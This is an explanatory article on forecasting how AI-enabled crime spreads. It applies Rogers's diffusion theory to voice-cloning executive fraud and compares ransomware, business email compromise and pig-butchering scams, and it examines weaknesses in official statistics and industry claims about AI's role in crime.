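# Forecasting how AI-enabled crime spreads across countries and industries

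## What is being forecast, and the ideas the forecast needs

Voice cloning uses AI to produce speech in a particular person's voice, often from a short recording. It has lawful uses, such as film dubbing and speech aids for people who have lost their voice. Criminals use it, along with AI-generated video of faces, to pose as a company's chief executive or lawyer and tell an employee to make a payment. The Polish technology site PurePC traced this fraud from a 2019 case to later ones at the engineering firm Arup, the carmaker Ferrari and the advertising group WPP in *Klonowanie głosu w przestępczości wymierzonej w firmy* (2026). Forecasting the spread of AI-enabled crime means estimating early whether a technique like this will stay with a few groups or turn up in most countries and industries.

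On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three people of using the technique to steal $129 million from companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The "super intelligence" consisted of generated voices and faces of executives and lawyers, according to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, as CBS News reported in *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. Police arrested two of the accused in Spain and one in the United Kingdom. The extradition requests are pending, and no court has tested the charges.

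A forecaster can ask whether the technique will spread beyond its first users and, if so, how fast. They can also ask which source countries (where offenders work from), target countries (where their victims are) and industries it will reach.

The answers can change independently of each other. The defendants in the New York case come from Spain, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The victims CBS News lists are hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island, a mutual fund company in Massachusetts, a pet food company in Florida and a financial technology company in the United Kingdom. This partial list covers two target countries and a wide range of industries. A hospital and a pet food maker have little in common except staff who can send large payments on instruction, so for this technique, which industries are hit may depend more on payment procedures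 than on what a company does.

An AI-enabled crime technique is a repeatable way of committing a crime in which an AI system does a step that people or simpler software did before, or that nobody could do before. In executive impersonation, that step is impersonating the executive on a phone or video call. The offenders still have to find out who can release a payment, and they still have to cash out, which means turning the proceeds into money they can safely spend. Edelson reports that one of the accused boasted of laundering $400 million, about three times the sum in the indictment. If the boast is true, that person was also laundering money from other crimes. Better voice models don't help with laundering, so a forecaster who tracks only the models will miss this part of the crime.

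### Three crimes that have already spread

Three older crimes serve as comparison cases.

Ransomware is malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays. Many ransomware groups also copy the victim's files and threaten to publish them. In 2025 the ten most reported variants most affected manufacturing, healthcare and government, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

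Business email compromise is a fraud against people who make payments as part of their work. IC3's *Business Email Compromise (BEC)* describes the usual form, in which an offender takes over a legitimate business email account by deception or hacking and uses it to cause a transfer the company never authorised. Payment orders given in a cloned voice developed from this crime, and the FBI classifies them as business email compromise.

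In a pig-butchering scam, offenders befriend or court a stranger online and then steer the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. The name comes from fattening a pig before slaughter, because the victim sees false profits and pays in more before the money disappears. *AI crime*, by the criminologist Maras, calls this hybrid investment fraud because the offenders first build a relationship and then exploit it. FBI analysts attribute these scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficking victims as forced labour, and put American losses at $7.2 billion in 2025. The scams are run from a few countries close together, but the money comes from the other side of the world.

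### Rogers's theory of diffusion

The standard account of how new practices spread comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers's 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. Rogers built a general theory on earlier research such as studies of how farmers took up new varieties of corn. He defined diffusion as a process in which word of an innovation passes through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. For a crime technique, the social system is the offenders who could use it, and the channels include forums, messaging apps, former partners and the news. In crime, diffusion is therefore the spread of a technique over time among offenders, countries and target industries.

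In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) explain how the theory applies to cybercrime. Each potential adopter passes through five stages: learning that the innovation exists, forming an opinion of it, deciding whether to adopt it, using it, and then keeping, adapting or dropping it. Forum talk is mostly evidence of the first two stages and a theft using AI is evidence of the fourth, so counting talk as use makes forecasts too high.

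Five attributes of an innovation affect how quickly people adopt it. Their effect depends on how potential adopters see them, which may differ from how an engineer would.

The first is relative advantage, the gain over what the adopter does already. Fraud groups will compare a call using a cloned voice with the emails they now send. Victims who complained to the FBI lost about $3 billion to business email compromise in 2025, and only 135 of the 24,768 complaints mentioned AI. Some victims surely failed to notice the AI, but emails are already so profitable that cloned calls have less room to look better.

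Compatibility is the fit with the adopter's needs, values and habits. A group that already has lists of finance staff and bank accounts to receive stolen money can add a phone call to its routine, whereas a gang of burglars would have to get both first. Complexity, the difficulty of understanding and using the innovation, slows adoption. Ease of trial speeds it up. For example, a group can clone one voice and ring one company before deciding whether to adopt the method.

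The fifth attribute is visibility of results. Crime is unusual here because offenders conceal their successes and companies conceal their losses. Other offenders can still learn that a technique pays, because prosecutors and journalists publish the figures. A press release with $129 million in its headline warns finance departments, but it also shows offenders how much the technique can earn.

The adoption curve plots the cumulative number of people who have adopted a practice over time, and it tends to look like a stretched S. It rises slowly at first because few people know of the practice and fewer can vouch for it. It steepens as each new adopter gives others someone to copy, then flattens once most of the people who would ever adopt the practice have done so. The level at which it flattens is called the ceiling.

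Rogers sorted adopters by their place on this curve:

| Group | Share of adopters | Cumulative share | Typical attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 2.5% | Tolerate uncertainty and like to try new things |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 16% | Choose carefully; their peers respect their opinion |
| Early majority | 34% | 50% | Follow the early adopters |
| Late majority | 34% | 84% | Want more evidence, or feel pressure to join |
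| Laggards | 16% | 100% | Distrust whatever disturbs their routine |

The percentages are a convention, because Rogers assumed that adoption dates form a bell curve and cut it at fixed distances from the average date. Innovators adopt more than two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) before the average, early adopters between one and two before it, and so on. Dupont and colleagues treat the percentages as indicative only, because some innovations produce steeper curves than others.

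The table can mislead forecasters because its percentages are shares of eventual adopters, and early on nobody knows how many there will be. Suppose police know of 50 groups that use cloned voices to order payments. If 2,000 groups will eventually do it, those 50 are the innovators and nearly all of the harm is still to come, but if only 60 will, the adoption curve is already flattening. The count of 50 fits both cases, so a forecaster needs other evidence about how many groups will eventually adopt the method.

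### Why offenders are unusual adopters

A fraud group can test an AI tool on a small scale, but it is harder for the group to see other groups' results or to buy from the same supplier again. An American farmer in the 1930s could do all three with hybrid corn by planting a few rows, looking at a neighbour's crop, and buying more seed from the same dealer the next spring.

Secrecy is one reason. Dupont and colleagues point out that forum members may hold back their most valuable knowledge to keep an edge over competitors or avoid police attention. Offenders also give up some efficiency for safety, so they may choose a slower tool that leaves fewer traces over one that saves time.

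Distrust can also slow the spread of criminal tools. The seller may be a swindler or an undercover officer, and a cheated buyer cannot go to court. Security firms' analysts use false identities on criminal forums. Offenders therefore have good reason to discount strangers' recommendations, which in Rogers's account carry an innovation from the early adopters to the majority.

Offenders also cannot openly raise money from banks or investors, so they must pay for new methods out of their takings or rent them from others. Crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools, access or labour, partly fills this gap because it can bring new techniques to offenders who lack the money or skill to develop them.

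Unlike hybrid corn, crime techniques have opponents, because police, banks and software companies try to make them fail. Dupont and colleagues describe attackers and defenders as being in a constant race. AI developers have joined the defenders by adding safeguards, which are measures to refuse, detect or block criminal use of their models. Safeguards are less effective on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Enforcement can also cause displacement, in which offenders move to another place, target or method. All of this changes the adoption curve. The cumulative number of adopters can never fall, but the number of offenders active in a given year can, and sometimes does after a wave of arrests.

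Some of the differences let offenders adopt AI faster. A hospital has to satisfy its lawyers, purchasing department and data protection officer before it can use a new AI system, while five people running a fraud can start using one the same day.

Researchers have applied Rogers's theory to lawbreaking only a few times. Dupont and colleagues collect examples, including Koller's use of the theory in 2010 to explain how subprime lending frauds spread through the financial industry. Another is Panas and Ninni's 2011 study of illegal music downloading among university students, which found that personal contact had influenced 80% of those who took it up. Both results support the theory, but mortgage lenders and students could talk to their colleagues and friends without much fear, so neither study tests it on people who have to hide from the police and from each other.

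### Reference classes and base rates

A builder promises a couple a new kitchen in six weeks. They could check the promise against the plans stage by stage, or they could ask ten neighbours how long their own kitchens took. If seven of the ten waited more than ten weeks, the couple should expect to wait that long too, however sensible the plans look. The ten kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to inform a forecast. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, here seven in ten for waits of more than ten weeks. It depends on which neighbours the couple asks, since owners of old houses with bad wiring would report longer waits than owners of new flats.

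Ransomware, business email compromise and pig-butchering scams form a biased reference class because all three are famous for having spread. Their base rate of spreading is three out of three, which doesn't help answer the forecaster's first question. They are much more useful for the other four questions, since their records contain dates, places and victims. Answering the first question also requires data on techniques that stalled, which are easy to overlook. Of 27 criminal AI products named in the forum threads Dupont and colleagues analysed from the first seven months of 2025, 21 were mentioned only once or twice.

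The record of older crimes is still a fair guide to some of the limits on AI-enabled crime, because offenders will still need partners they can trust and a way to cash out. It is a weaker guide to the limits set by skill, since a model may supply skill that offenders once had to learn or hire. The next technique could therefore spread much faster than ransomware did. How well the record applies to a technique depends on which of these limits it most, and that can differ between a phone call with a cloned voice and a piece of malware.

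### Four milestones

To compare crimes of very different size, a forecaster can record the same four dates for each.

| Milestone | Date to record | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| First documented case | Earliest crime that a court, police force, victim or investigator has described | Earlier cases may have escaped notice |
| First sale as a service | First offer of the technique, for sale or hire, to other offenders | The product may not work, or may not exist |
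| Victims on three continents | Date by which documented cases cover three continents | Police and press in some countries report far more than in others |
| Own category in official statistics | First year for which a national authority publishes a separate count | Agencies revise their categories slowly |

The intervals between the dates matter more than the dates. A short gap between the first case and the first sale means the technique soon became available to people who could not have devised it. The first sale may also be an early-warning indicator, a measurable sign that tends to appear before a technique causes widespread harm. The time between the indicator and the harm is the lead time. A lead time of a few weeks is of little use to a government that needs a year to change a rule.

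Cloned-voice fraud against companies had passed the third milestone by October 2026 at the latest, since PurePC describes cases from the United States, Europe and Asia. Whether it has passed the fourth is less clear. IC3 assigns each complaint one crime type, such as ransomware or business email compromise, and AI is not one of the types. "AI Related" is a descriptor, an extra tag for complaints that contain some reference to AI. The FBI first published figures for this tag for 2025, when it covered 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. That edition was also the first in the report's 25 years to include a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. A tag for any mention of AI is too broad to count as a category for one technique. Even the figures for tagged complaints of business email compromise, 135 complaints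 and $30 million in losses, do not separate cloned voices from emails written by a chatbot.

Pig-butchering scams are a borderline case. They too have no crime type of their own in the American figures, which count them as investment fraud, but the FBI publishes a separate total for cryptocurrency investment fraud, which is enough under the table's rule. Dates from other countries will be harder to compare. Maras finds that there are no worldwide standard definitions, categories or reporting systems for AI crime, so two countries could reach the fourth milestone years apart even if the crime occurs at the same rate in both. It is safer to take the date for every crime from the same agency.

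## Deciding what to count

Even one agency's figures depend on what it counts. An agency tracking an AI-enabled crime technique could count the offenders using it, the tools on sale, the attempts, the victims or the money lost. These measures can move in opposite directions. If email companies get better at blocking fake invoices, offenders may send twice as many while victims lose less, so whether the crime is growing depends on the measure.

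| Measure | Who holds the data | What the data miss | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | Police, courts, collectors of forum posts | Groups that neither post nor get caught | Days for posts, years for convictions |
| Tools on sale | Firms that watch criminal markets or trace payments | Private sales, home-made tools, whether the product works | Days |
| Attempts | Banks, email and phone companies, AI developers | Attempts that nobody noticed | None for the firm, weeks or months for everyone else |
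| Victims | Police and complaint centres | Victims who do not report | 3 to 15 months for an annual report |
| Money lost | Police, consumer agencies, blockchain-analysis firms | Unreported losses and indirect costs | As for victims, with later revisions |

### What each measure misses

An adoption curve plots offenders, who are the hardest of the five to count. Researchers usually try to count them through criminal forums. Dupont and colleagues used a search tool from the security company Flare Systems, which returned 12,707 threads on AI and its malicious uses. They kept 163, with messages from 1,661 people, so a chart of the raw results would have shown mostly threads they rejected. Keyword searches also return irrelevant posts. The keyword list in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's forum archive, includes "model", "prompt" and "Gemini",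 which also occur in posts about phones and horoscopes.

Even an accurate count of posts measures how much people discuss AI-enabled crime, which may differ from how much of it they commit. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, sorts posts by the stage of the crime they concern. Of more than 1,000 AI-related events, only 8 belong to the two stages in which offenders carry out the fraud and extract the money. Either few offenders use AI in those stages, or those who do don't post about it. In the stage where AI comes up most, posts about it attract no more engagement than other posts, which suggests that members now find the subject ordinary. People stop remarking on ordinary tools, so mentions could level off while use keeps rising.

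Research by Socure, a company that checks customers' identities, suggests that AI is expanding consumer fraud and that offenders are targeting more businesses (Singal, 2026, *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones*). Socure sells protection against such fraud, so it gains from the finding. Counting offenders from identity checks also depends on recognising when one person uses several identities, which offenders who use other people's genuine details try to prevent.

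Tools are easier to count because sellers have to advertise, and adverts can appear before much harm has occurred. But a list of products gives the same weight to one that nobody buys and one that thousands use. Lighthouse, a Chinese-language seller on the messaging app Telegram that offers hundreds of templates for fake websites, would count as one tool. In 20 days its customers set up about 200,000 fraudulent sites aimed at people in at least 121 countries, according to *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), submitted to a US Senate committee on behalf of the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis.

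Attempts are the best early measure of what offenders are trying to do, but private firms hold most of the records. Some firms pool theirs in shared databases such as the UK's National Fraud Database, where they filed more than 220,000 cases between January and June 2026. Muncaster (2026) reported the figure in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* on 19 August, seven weeks after the period ended, which is quick for crime figures. A rise in recorded attempts may still mean only that firms have better detection software.

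Victim counts come out more slowly. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so a fraud from January 2025 took about 15 months to appear in them. Many frauds are never counted. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) lists guilt, shame and fear of blame among the reasons victims of romance scams stay silent.

Agencies' totals for money lost differ by billions of dollars, even though it looks like the most solid measure. For 2025, the FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses from online crime. The US Federal Trade Commission, which collects consumers' reports, counted $15.9 billion in fraud losses, according to Apetrei (2026), *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*. Part of the gap arises because the FBI also takes complaints from businesses.

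The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is 7.1 times the FBI's total. The federation's estimates for cryptocurrency ($80.7 billion) and AI-enabled fraud ($6.3 billion) are also 7.1 times the FBI's figures for those categories. The AI estimate therefore seems to be the FBI's figure multiplied by a constant, which assumes that victims of AI-enabled fraud report as often as other victims and adds no evidence about AI.

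Some crimes look small when measured by money lost. Ransomware accounts for $32 million of the FBI's 2025 total, a sixth of the losses to lottery and inheritance scams. The FBI warns that this figure is artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, files and equipment, and because some victims report no loss.

Blockchain data are flawed in a different way, because they always understate the latest year. In January 2026 Chainalysis had traced at least $14 billion in cryptocurrency to scams in 2025, and it expected the total to pass $17 billion as it identified more of the scammers' accounts. Comparing the first figure for 2025 with the updated figure for 2024 may therefore show a slowdown that didn't happen, so forecasters should compare first estimates with other years' first estimates.

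### Places and industries

Complaints show where victims live but seldom where the offenders were, since a caller can fake a number and money can cross several borders in an hour. Identifying source countries requires other evidence, such as arrests, raids, accounts from people who escaped scam centres, and the movement of money.

After removing the trend and seasonal effects, Chainalysis found that payments into pig-butchering scams had dropped during the Chinese New Year holiday since around 2022. Victims in Ohio have no reason to stop paying that week, so the dip suggests that many of the people working the scams take it off. This method can point to a region, but it can't distinguish Cambodia from Myanmar, and it would fail for a group that works through the holidays.

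The two geographies are easy to confuse in police data. European countries issued 38% of the fraud alerts that national police sent through INTERPOL in 2024 and 2025. An alert usually means that police in one country want help with a suspect or case that may be in another, so the percentage reflects where police asked for help. A map of alerts by issuing country would show police activity, with the highest level in Europe.

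Industries present a simpler problem. The FBI lists the sectors that the leading ransomware variants hit most, but not how many organisations each sector contains. Suppose 300 of a country's 60,000 manufacturers and 100 of its 2,000 hospitals report an attack. Manufacturing leads the list, yet a hospital's risk is 5% and a manufacturer's 0.5%. The denominator should match the crime. For fraudulent payment orders given in a cloned voice, it might be the number of companies where one employee can release a large sum, since the others are hardly exposed. Reporting rules also affect the comparison, because a hospital that must disclose a breach of patient records will look more vulnerable than a factory that doesn't have to disclose an attack.

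### When better reporting looks like spread

Suppose a fraud has exactly 1,000 victims every year in some country. Police record 5% of cases, so the first year's statistics show 50. Then the government opens an online reporting form and a television programme covers the fraud. Police now record 10% of cases, the statistics show 100, and newspapers report that the crime has doubled, although the number of victims hasn't changed. Statistics can also hide a real increase. If real cases then doubled to 2,000 while the recorded share fell back to 5%, the statistics would stay at 100.

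INTERPOL's assessment reports that fraud-related alerts rose by 54% between 2024 and 2025. In its key findings, INTERPOL presents the rise as a sign that police are collaborating more effectively, and some pages later as a sign of the scale of the crisis. Both may be true, but further evidence is needed to tell how much of the rise each explains.

Victim surveys help because they ask a sample of the public about crimes, including unreported ones. They work poorly for new techniques. If a cloned voice had defrauded one adult in 2,000, a survey of 30,000 people would find about 15 victims, too few to show a trend. Household surveys also leave out companies. A cheaper check is to compare the technique with other crimes that reach the police by the same route. If complaints of every kind doubled, a doubling in cloned-voice complaints probably reflects more reporting. A technique's share of complaints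 is therefore usually a safer measure than its count.

News reports have an extra weakness because journalists decide what is worth covering. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers reports of AI incidents. One entry, *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), records a whole year of scams as a single incident. Its AI-generated summary also attributes $14 billion in losses to AI tools, but that was Chainalysis's total for all cryptocurrency scams.

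### Was AI used at all?

A ransom note doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote it. The FBI's "AI Related" tag, which covers 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses for 2025, depends on what complainants mention. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the bureau's warning that its AI figures may be too low. They may also be too high in places, because someone who lost money to a fake company promising profits from AI trading could mention AI even if the offenders never used any. Nobody knows the size of either error.

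In 2025 a much larger number circulated, with AI said to be behind about 80% of ransomware attacks. It came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Two of the four named authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

The percentage depends on which groups the paper labels AI-enabled. It gives eight ransomware groups that label and counts all 2,272 attacks attributed to them in 2024. If a gang used a chatbot once to polish a ransom note, all its attacks that year would count. Some of the labels also look poorly supported. For Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but it counts all 314 of the group's attacks from 2024.

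Siegel and colleagues calculate their 80.83% figure by dividing by 2,811, which they call the total number of recorded ransomware events. But 2,811 is exactly the number of 2024 attacks by the ten groups listed in another of the paper's tables, so it leaves out every other ransomware gang. The 80.83% is the share of those attacks carried out by eight of the ten groups. The other two, Play and Medusa, account for the remaining 539. The table's heading describes all ten groups as "AI associated", so the same method could have produced 100%.

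The wording also grew stronger with repetition. In the body of the paper, groups that use AI carried out 80% of the attacks, but in its summary AI "drives" 80% of them. By September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) described more than 2,272 attacks as "powered by artificial intelligence".

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the ransomware groups, objected that the paper described almost every major group as using AI but gave no evidence, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* noted that other critics could not see how the researchers had established that AI played a part. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. MIT Sloan took the paper down. Siegel replied that its main points were that AI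 use in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. He is right that a way to measure it is needed, as the problems with the paper's own figure show.

In March 2026 INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI-enhanced fraud "is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". The announcement gives no source, but the full assessment calls the figure an estimate and cites Chainalysis in a footnote. After a few retellings, Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* presented the estimate as something "investigators believe", though it came from Chainalysis analysts who compared two sets of cryptocurrency accounts.

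According to Burns Koven, scams that had made visible cryptocurrency payments to Chinese sellers of face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models took in $3.2 million each on average, against $719,000 for scams without such payments. The first figure is about 4.5 times the second, but both are revenues before the cost of software, staff and money laundering, so the ratio doesn't measure the difference in profit. The second group also includes scams that use AI, since many buy their tools through ordinary payment channels.

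Better-organised groups may buy more of everything, including AI. Suppose large groups take $4 million per scam and small ones $400,000, and AI makes no difference to either. If 80% of AI buyers are large and 10% of the other groups are, AI buyers average $3.28 million per scam and the others $760,000. The 4.3-fold difference comes entirely from group size.

The testimony contains a strong hint that this is happening. Scams that bought phishing kits (ready-made tools for stealing passwords and card details) were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. The more likely explanation is that serious operations buy kits and amateurs don't, since a kit is very unlikely to multiply a fraudster's income by 688. Large operations also make more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to spot one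 that went to an AI seller.

The testimony also reports that scams linked to AI sellers received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for other scams, and had median daily revenue of $4,838, against $518. Both figures are about nine times higher for the linked scams, so the typical payment seems to be about the same size in both groups. If AI is helping, this fits better with scammers handling more victims at once than with their taking more money from each, though dividing a median by an average gives only a rough estimate. A fairer test would follow the same operations before and after their first payment to an AI seller, and compare them with operations of similar size that never made one. Chainalysis has the payment dates and could attempt this, but an outside team should check the result because the company sells its analysis to governments and businesses.

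The same doubts about method apply to the INTERPOL finding reported in *AI Accounts for Over Half of Cybercrime in Africa, Says Interpol* (Muncaster, 2026).

### Writing a question that can be settled

"Will AI-enabled payment fraud become common?" sounds like a forecasting question, but two people could agree on every fact in 2028 and still argue about the answer. A usable version names a measure, a threshold, a source and a date:

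*Will at least 2% of the business email compromise complaints that IC3 receives in 2027 carry its "AI Related" tag, according to the first edition of the IC3 annual report for that year, if the FBI publishes it by 31 December 2028?*

The measure is a share, so a general rise in reporting will not settle the question by itself. In 2025 the share was about 0.55%, so reaching 2% would mean nearly a fourfold rise in two years. A threshold of 0.6% could be reached with little more than a change in how victims describe their losses, and a threshold of 50% would be too obviously out of reach to be worth forecasting. Naming the first edition prevents a dispute if the FBI later revises its totals.

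Doubtful cases need a rule before anyone makes a forecast. This question counts every complaint with the FBI's AI tag and no others. That includes tagged complaints where the victim was probably wrong about the AI, and excludes untagged ones where the call was almost certainly fake. Forecasters calculate the percentage from the published counts, without rounding up. If the FBI stops breaking the tag down by crime type, changes its definition or misses the deadline, the question is void, and forecasters get no credit for predicting this.

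This rule gives a definite answer, but the answer depends partly on whether victims notice AI and mention it. A forecaster who cares more about cloned voices can ask a second question that counts only cases in which a court, a police force or the victim company has described the evidence, such as a recording of the call or software on a seized laptop. Two people should classify each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. That count will be far smaller and will overrepresent countries with busy prosecutors, so it should be reported alongside the FBI's share and never added to it.

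## Ransomware as a reference case

Ransomware has the longest record of the three comparison crimes. It begins in December 1989, when the American biologist Joseph Popp mailed about 20,000 floppy disks, labeled as information about AIDS, to magazine subscribers and people who had attended an AIDS conference. After the user had started the computer about 90 times, a program on the disk hid the folders, scrambled the file names and displayed a demand for at least $189, to be sent to a post office box in Panama.

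Nearly every step of the scheme was impractical. Popp had to copy and post each disk, and victims had to send money abroad to an address that police could watch. The scrambling worked the same way on every computer, so specialists soon released a free repair program. Police arrested Popp within months, and a British court later found him unfit to stand trial.

### The payment problem

In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung showed that an offender could stop specialists from repairing a victim's files if the program locked them with one key and the offender kept the only key that unlocked them. Email made such programs cheap to deliver. From about 2004, programs such as Gpcode, which mostly hit Russian-speaking users, locked files and demanded payment, but mistakes in the encryption let analysts recover many victims' files.

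Offenders took longer to find a good way to collect payment. A bank could trace or reverse a transfer. Prepaid vouchers from shops left less of a trail, but each held only a few hundred dollars and the issuer could freeze it. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, removed these limits. An offender can receive any sum from any country, no company can cancel the payment, and software can check which victim has paid.

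CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, combined sound encryption with delivery by email and through a network of hijacked computers. Its operators demanded about $300 in Bitcoin or vouchers. The US Department of Justice estimated that it had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014, about half of them in the United States.

A ransom paid in bitcoin is easier to collect than to spend, because every payment stays on a public ledger. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid 75 bitcoin (about $4.4 million) in 2021, and US authorities recovered most of the coins a month later.

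### Ransomware for hire

In May 2015 a website named Tox began letting any visitor create ransomware for free, taking 20% of the ransoms. Some histories call Reveton, whose makers worked with outside distributors from 2012, the first ransomware service. Fisher, Pieri and colleagues date the wider move to ransomware as a service to 2016–2018 in *Vendor Communication Themes in Darknet Ransomware-as-a-Service (RaaS) Advertisements*, for which they collected 105 adverts from 49 vendors on 26 hidden online markets. From 2018 the developers of GandCrab, one of the most successful services, took 30–40% of the revenue and gave their partners a control panel and technical support.

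Ransomware work eventually split into separate trades. Developers write the program, collect the payments and recruit partners, known as affiliates. Access brokers break into company networks and sell the access. Affiliates buy that access or find their own, run the program and negotiate with the victim. An affiliate who can talk an employee into giving up a password doesn't need to write any code. Spanish and German police dismantled the KillSec gang in 2026 and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*).

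Fisher and colleagues point out that when many attackers share the same code, a defence that stops one of them will probably stop the others.

In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus draws on interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former offenders in 20 countries to explain how offenders built an industry despite distrusting each other. One reason is that online marketplaces let them check reputations and punish cheats. These markets were flourishing by the early 2000s, so ransomware sellers had somewhere to advertise from the start.

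Partners still cheat each other. The Gentlemen, one of the two largest gangs of 2026, began when an affiliate left a rival, Qilin, over an unpaid commission of about $48,000, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). Check Point sells protection against such attacks.

### Worms and stolen files

In May 2017 WannaCry copied itself from computer to computer through a flaw in Windows and reached about 150 countries within days. The offenders did not have to choose or contact victims. They earned only about $140,000, partly because they had no automatic way to tell who had paid. NotPetya followed in June and damaged files so badly that paying could not restore them. The number of countries hit rose sharply that summer, but it was a poor basis for forecasting because the gangs that came to dominate ransomware attacked organisations that could pay large sums.

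Those organisations often had backups, which can restore lost files but can't stop a gang from publishing stolen copies. In November 2019 a gang called Maze copied files from Allied Universal, an American security company, before locking them, and published some when the company did not pay.

| Milestone | Date for ransomware | Doubt about the date |
|---|---|---|
| First documented case | December 1989, the AIDS disk | Little |
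| First sale as a service | 2015 at the latest, Tox | Reveton may qualify from 2012 |
| Victims on three continents | 2013 at the latest, CryptoLocker | Popp's mailing may have managed it in 1989 |
| Own category in official statistics | 2015 at the latest, with 2,453 complaints to IC3 | Earlier IC3 editions also discuss ransomware |

Ransomware took 24 years to get from the AIDS disk to CryptoLocker, then reached the remaining milestones within about two years. An analyst in 2005 would have found a 16-year-old crime with few known users and could reasonably have concluded that it had stalled. That judgement would have held for eight more years and then failed badly, mainly because of a payment system built for other purposes. Forecasters should therefore record why a technique stalled. If the reason was that criminals had no safe way to collect the money, forecasters should keep watching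 payment systems.

The 24-year delay would make a poor base rate, though, because few companies kept their essential records on internet-connected computers for much of that time. The delay was under five years if counted from the launch of Bitcoin.

Publishing stolen files caught on much faster. Maze did it in November 2019, and during 2020 at least 19 gangs attacked organisations that then appeared on extortion sites, counting only victims in four countries. Gangs already had access, a payment channel and negotiators, so they only had to add a website. Adding a cloned voice to a working payment fraud is more like this change than like Popp's disk.

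### Victims that gangs name

The websites, known as leak sites, also gave researchers a new way to count attacks. *Ransomware report*, from the network security company NordLayer, draws on more than 200 of them. A typical entry names the company, describes the attack and sometimes shows samples of the stolen files, often with a countdown to their publication. NordLayer then looks up each company's country, size and industry.

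The gangs write the leak-site entries themselves, and both they and the security firms benefit from a high total. CYFIRMA's *Tracking Ransomware* (2026) cautions that the entries are unverified claims and may include duplicates, disputed cases and old attacks. The dates are also unreliable. For example, The Gentlemen posted 32 victims on the day its site opened in September 2025, according to GuidePoint Security's *Q3 2025 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2025).

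Leak-site counts omit many victims who pay quickly, because they pay to avoid being named. Leaked chats from one gang, Silent Ransom Group, revealed several such victims, according to *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) by Coveware, a firm that helps companies respond to extortion. Gangs also rank differently in Coveware's cases than on leak sites. Qilin accounted for 4% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026 but 13% of the victims on leak sites.

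Gangs tend not to list victims who pay, so the number of listed victims can rise when more victims refuse to pay. If gangs attack 1,000 companies and list only those that don't pay, they list 500 when half pay and 800 when a fifth pay. The count rises by 60% even though the number of attacks is the same.

The security firm BlackFog's widely repeated estimate is that nearly 85% of ransomware attacks, or 1,510, went unreported in the third quarter of 2025 (BetaNews, *Q3 ransomware attacks up 36 percent year-on-year*). Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2025) lists 1,517 attacks for the same quarter, so "unreported" probably means that the victim never disclosed the attack, even though the gang did, and not that leak sites missed it.

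Ransomware trackers roughly agree on the number of victims per quarter but sometimes agree poorly on the trend. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* (2025) gives 1,592 victims for that quarter, close to Comparitech's total. The gap is wider for the second quarter of 2026, with 2,581 from NordLayer and 2,139 in Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026). For the third quarter, Check Point counted 2,830, and Coker's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports a Comparitech count of 2,627. Comparing NordLayer's second-quarter number with Comparitech's third-quarter number gives growth of 2%, while Check Point's figures for the same two quarters give 32%.

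### Gangs in four countries, 2020 to 2022

In *Examining the activities and careers of ransomware criminal groups*, an Australian Institute of Criminology study of leak-site data, Whelan, Bright and colleagues (2025) found 865 attacks over three years on organisations in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They took a list of attacks from the security company Recorded Future and added details from other public sources.

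| Year | Attacks | Active gangs | Attacks per gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 218 | 19 | 11.5 |
| 2021 | 338 | 38 | 8.9 |
| 2022 | 309 | 42 | 7.4 |

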